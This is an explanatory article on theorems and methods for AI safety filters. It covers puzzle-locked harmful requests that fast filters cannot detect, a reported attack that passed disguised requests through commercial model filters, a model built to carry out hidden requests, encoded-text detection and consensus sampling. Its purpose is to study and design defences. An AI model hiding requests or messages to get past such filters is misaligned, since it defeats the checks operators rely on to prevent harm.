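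Solving the puzzle in the proof requires repeatedly squaring a number and keeping only the remainder after division by a large number n. Each squaring needs the result of the one before, so extra processors don't help. The only known shortcut requires the prime factors of n. Nobody has proved that no other shortcut exists, although decades of experience suggest there is none. A sufficiently powerful quantum computer could factor n and solve the puzzle quickly. Newer puzzles may withstand quantum computers, but Ball and colleagues leave extending the theorem to those puzzles for future work.

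A suitably prepared puzzle looks like random data to anyone without the time to solve it. Innocent prompts also vary at random, since people can ask for the same thing in many ways. Ball and colleagues show that a request locked inside such a puzzle can, in principle, take the place of this random variation. The filter doesn't have time to solve the puzzle, so it can't distinguish the prompt from an innocent one, but the model has enough time to solve it and recover the request.

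The rest is a proof by contradiction. Suppose a fast filter could tell the concealed requests from innocent prompts. Someone could then use it to distinguish locked puzzles from random data without doing the computation, which the assumption rules out, so no such filter exists. The argument doesn't depend on how the filter works, so it applies equally to word lists, embeddings and guard models.

Ball and colleagues also prove versions in which the model cooperates with the attacker. These rule out even filters slower than the model, as long as the filters run in polynomial time, which means their running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the cryptographic key's length.

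| What the filter does | Filters ruled out | Main assumption | Special condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks prompts | Much faster than the model | Time-lock puzzles exist | None between attacker and model |
| Blocks prompts | Any polynomial-time filter | One-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse | Attacker and model share a secret |
| Blocks prompts | Any polynomial-time filter | Public-key encryption | The model has a public key that the attacker uses |
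| Blocks or rewrites prompts | Any polynomial-time filter | Watermarks that survive the rewriting | Attacker and model share a secret |
| Blocks answers | Any polynomial-time filter | Time-lock puzzles exist | The harm is hard to recognise from the answer |

The result on rewriting matters because normalisation and spelling repair both rewrite text. But the result covers only the kinds of edits that a watermark can survive, and no known watermark survives every edit.

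### The output-filter theorem

In the input-filter theorem, M′ gives its harmful answer openly, so an output filter could still catch it. Ball and colleagues point out that if harm is easy to recognise, an output filter is trivial to build. Their second theorem therefore concerns answers whose harm is hard to recognise. Their example is a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly excluding certain kinds of clients.

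The output filter receives both the prompt and the answer, and it can run for longer than the model. A harmfulness measure H scores each answer, with 0 meaning harmless. The score represents the answer's eventual effects in the world, so neither the model nor the filter has access to H, though both may have learned from examples of harmful and harmless answers.

For any model M and any prompt x, the theorem gives a new model M′ and a new measure H′. M′ produces answers that count as harmful under H′, but no efficient filter can distinguish them from M's answers to x. M′ takes about as much time to run as M, but computing H′ can take exponentially longer because it involves solving a puzzle that neither the model nor the filter has time to solve.

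The measure of harm therefore changes along with the model. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) makes this explicit by restating the theorem in its own notation. H′ almost always agrees with H on M's answers to x, so the change is small for ordinary text. But the theorem doesn't show that filters must fail for a definition of harm fixed in advance. An expert can recognise plain-language instructions for a weapon by reading them, and the proof doesn't rule out a classifier that can do the same.

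Ball and colleagues conclude more broadly that carrying out an answer in the world is the only way to judge how harmful it is. This is true of the answers they constructed, but it seems too strong for answers whose harm is clear from reading them.

### Bad cases exist, but how common are they?

Ball and colleagues designed the model M′ to look for locked requests and carry them out. Marinov and Fitzgerald stress that the theorem doesn't show that an honestly trained model already has such a weakness.

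Ball and colleagues acknowledge that their model may seem contrived, but say that flaws that seem purely theoretical can become real. In 2016, for example, attackers used such a flaw in Ethereum contracts to steal more than $60 million. This single case doesn't show how often that happens.

Their argument about regulation is better. An outside body that can't inspect models would need a filter that works on every model, so a single model on which the filter fails is enough to refute a general guarantee. They conclude that auditors should have access to models' weights.

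Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) goes further than the theorem by suggesting that there will always be a way through any filter, including those of future technologies. In the article, Gluch says the question was whether people can align models from outside without understanding how they work inside, and the article reports that the answer is a resounding no. That answer is right for a guarantee covering all possible models, but it doesn't follow that every particular model and filter has an exploitable gap.

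*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, November 2026) shows how a filter can make infinitely many errors and still be useful. It proves that a perfect output filter for a model that can produce any finite text exists if and only if the policy is decidable, meaning that some algorithm always finishes and correctly determines whether a text breaks the rules. A ban on listed phrases is decidable, but a ban on programs that would ever perform some harmful action when run is not, because no algorithm can predict this for every program.

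If a policy is undecidable, every filter makes infinitely many mistakes, and a filter that catches every forbidden text also blocks infinitely many permitted ones. But infinitely many mistakes don't imply a high error rate. There are infinitely many square numbers, for example, yet they make up only 0.1% of the numbers up to a million and 0.0001% of those up to a trillion. Amer and colleagues state that their results set no minimum for the average error.

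No amount of computing power is enough to settle Amer and colleagues' undecidable cases. By contrast, a filter with as much time as the model could solve the puzzle in the input-filter theorem, but it would no longer be lightweight.

### Filters the theorem does not cover

The input-filter theorem doesn't rule out a filter as strong as the model, though an attacker might still find prompts that fool such a filter for other reasons. The theorem also doesn't cover probes, which read the model's activations and so use computation the model has already done.

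The result also requires innocent prompts to be varied enough to hide a request in. If a service only lets users choose from ten fixed questions, its filter can check each prompt against the list, so users can't conceal a request in one.

Controlling a software agent's actions may be easier than judging text. Amer and colleagues prove that a monitor can perfectly enforce a ban on specific actions if it sees every action before it happens and can stop it. For example, a monitor could stop an agent from deleting files whatever encoding the request came in. But the policy has to specify the banned actions, and the same action can be harmful in one setting and useful in another.

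### Missing examples or missing computing power?

Most known failures on unfamiliar encodings have a simpler cause than the one the theorem describes. Reflex-Guard had enough computing power but lacked a fast decoding step for Base64. Kabir and colleagues' Bangla classifier also had enough computing power, but it lacked training examples in Latin letters.

By contrast, Ball and colleagues write that better training data can't overcome the barrier they describe. Even a filter trained on a million labeled concealed requests would fail on the next one, because recognising it takes more computation than the filter can do. To check whether a filter faces this barrier or just lacks a decoder or examples, developers could supply what is missing and test it again on new harmful and harmless text. If the filter improves within its usual time limit, the barrier did not cause the earlier failures.

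Quanta Magazine describes an attack, inspired by the theorem, in which filters on Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok passed disguised requests that the models could interpret. Jaiden Fairoze, who led the work, said the attack "didn't really use any actual cryptography". It shows that commercial services can be vulnerable when a filter is weaker than the model it guards, but a better filter might recognise that particular disguise.

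### Refusing what the filter can't read

A filter could refuse anything that looks encoded, without decoding it. *Broken-Token* (Zychlinski and Kainan, 2025) describes a way to do this that takes very little compute. Tokenizers split encoded text into unusually short pieces, so the filter only has to calculate the average number of characters per token.

In their example, an English passage of 613 characters takes 128 tokens with GPT-4o's tokenizer, or about 4.8 characters per token. An enciphered version of the same length takes 294 tokens, or about 2.1 characters per token. The best threshold for this tokenizer was 2.92, so the filter would pass the original and block the enciphered version.

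Zychlinski and Kainan tested the method with four tokenizers on about 20,000 English prompts and five altered versions of each. Accuracy was between 99.7% and 99.9%. When they compared ordinary prompts with one encoding at a time, using GPT-4o's tokenizer, accuracy was 99.6% for each of four very different encodings. Because these figures are identical, most of the mistakes were probably ordinary prompts wrongly flagged. If all of them were, the false positive rate was about 0.8%, or 8,000 wrong flags per million ordinary English messages.

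The filter would probably flag more harmless text on a service with more varied traffic. Accuracy fell sharply when the comparison included languages such as Chinese and Arabic. Zychlinski and Kainan suggest using GPT-2's tokenizer as a second check to recognise these scripts, but they did not test encoded text written in them. Their test prompts also came from collections of ordinary instructions and questions, not from files of code or data. Certificates, long identifiers and compressed program code may well split into short tokens too, and so may harmless text in languages that are rare in the tokenizer's training data.

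The filter can check a few tokens at a time to find encoded passages inside ordinary text. Like a word list, it is then more likely to flag longer documents. An operator could instead decode the passage if possible, or ask the user to resend it in plain language.

A filter also can't get around the input-filter theorem by refusing text it can't read. In the proof, the filter can't distinguish the concealed requests from ordinary prompts, so it could refuse them only by refusing many ordinary prompts too.

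Refusal can come with guarantees under stronger assumptions. Marinov and Fitzgerald describe a 2020 result by Goldwasser and colleagues for a classifier that abstains whenever two rules of a given type both fit its training examples but label a new input differently. Suppose the rules are thresholds on a single score, and the training examples are safe at 2 and 3 and unsafe at 7 and 9. Every threshold between 3 and 7 fits these examples. All of these thresholds label 8 as unsafe, but some label 5 as safe and others label it as unsafe, so the classifier abstains on 5.

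If the correct rule is one of those considered, the classifier is never wrong when it gives an answer. With enough training examples, it also rarely abstains on familiar inputs. But moderation labels are often debatable, so there may be no simple rule that fits them all. Rules in a richer set would conflict more often, and the classifier would need many more examples to avoid abstaining on ordinary text.

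### When defence is possible

Later work examines when a defender can succeed despite having less computing power. Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025), in *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, studied classification tasks that a computer can learn efficiently. For a computing budget S, they proved that at least one of two things exists:

- an attack with a budget of about S that fools every defender with a budget far below √S, without looking unusual to them
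- a defence with a budget of about S that withstands every attacker with a budget far below √S, either by answering correctly or by noticing the attack.

If one side has a budget of a million operations, the weaker side has far fewer than a thousand. Gluch and colleagues call either outcome good news, because developers can use the defence if one exists, and can stop looking for one at that budget if the attack exists. The theorem doesn't establish which outcome applies to moderation.

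They also constructed a task in which a defender that does extra computation after seeing an input is stronger than any defender that publishes a fixed model in advance. The task is artificial and the proof needs several cryptographic assumptions, but the result supports the idea of using more computation on difficult inputs. A cascade does this, but it wouldn't help with prompts that its first check doesn't flag.

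Another approach avoids judging the answer's content at all. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, note that an answer can contain a hidden message or a security hole that no inspection will reveal. Their method compares how likely several models would be to produce the same answer. It picks a model at random, takes an answer y from it, and accepts the answer with probability

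(average of the s lowest probabilities of y) / (average of all k probabilities of y),

where k is the number of models and s is the number that the operator assumes to be safe. If it accepts nothing after R attempts, it gives no answer.

Suppose two of three models are safe. If all three give an answer the same probability, the method always accepts it. If the two safe models give it a probability of 0.001 and the third gives it 0.4, the ratio is 0.001 / 0.134, so the method accepts it less than 1% of the time. An unsafe model therefore can't easily get an answer accepted if the other two would almost never give it.

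The probability of an unsafe answer is at most R times the average for the s safest models. If that average is one in a million and R is 10, the limit is one in 100,000. The operator doesn't need to know which models are safe or define what counts as unsafe.

This protection depends on the safe models often giving similar probabilities to the same answers. Safe models may still differ widely in these probabilities, in which case the system often gives no answer. Kalai and colleagues expect the method to work better against a flaw planted in one model than against jailbreaks, because the same jailbreak often works on many models. If an encoded request gets the same harmful answer from all of them, the system may return it.
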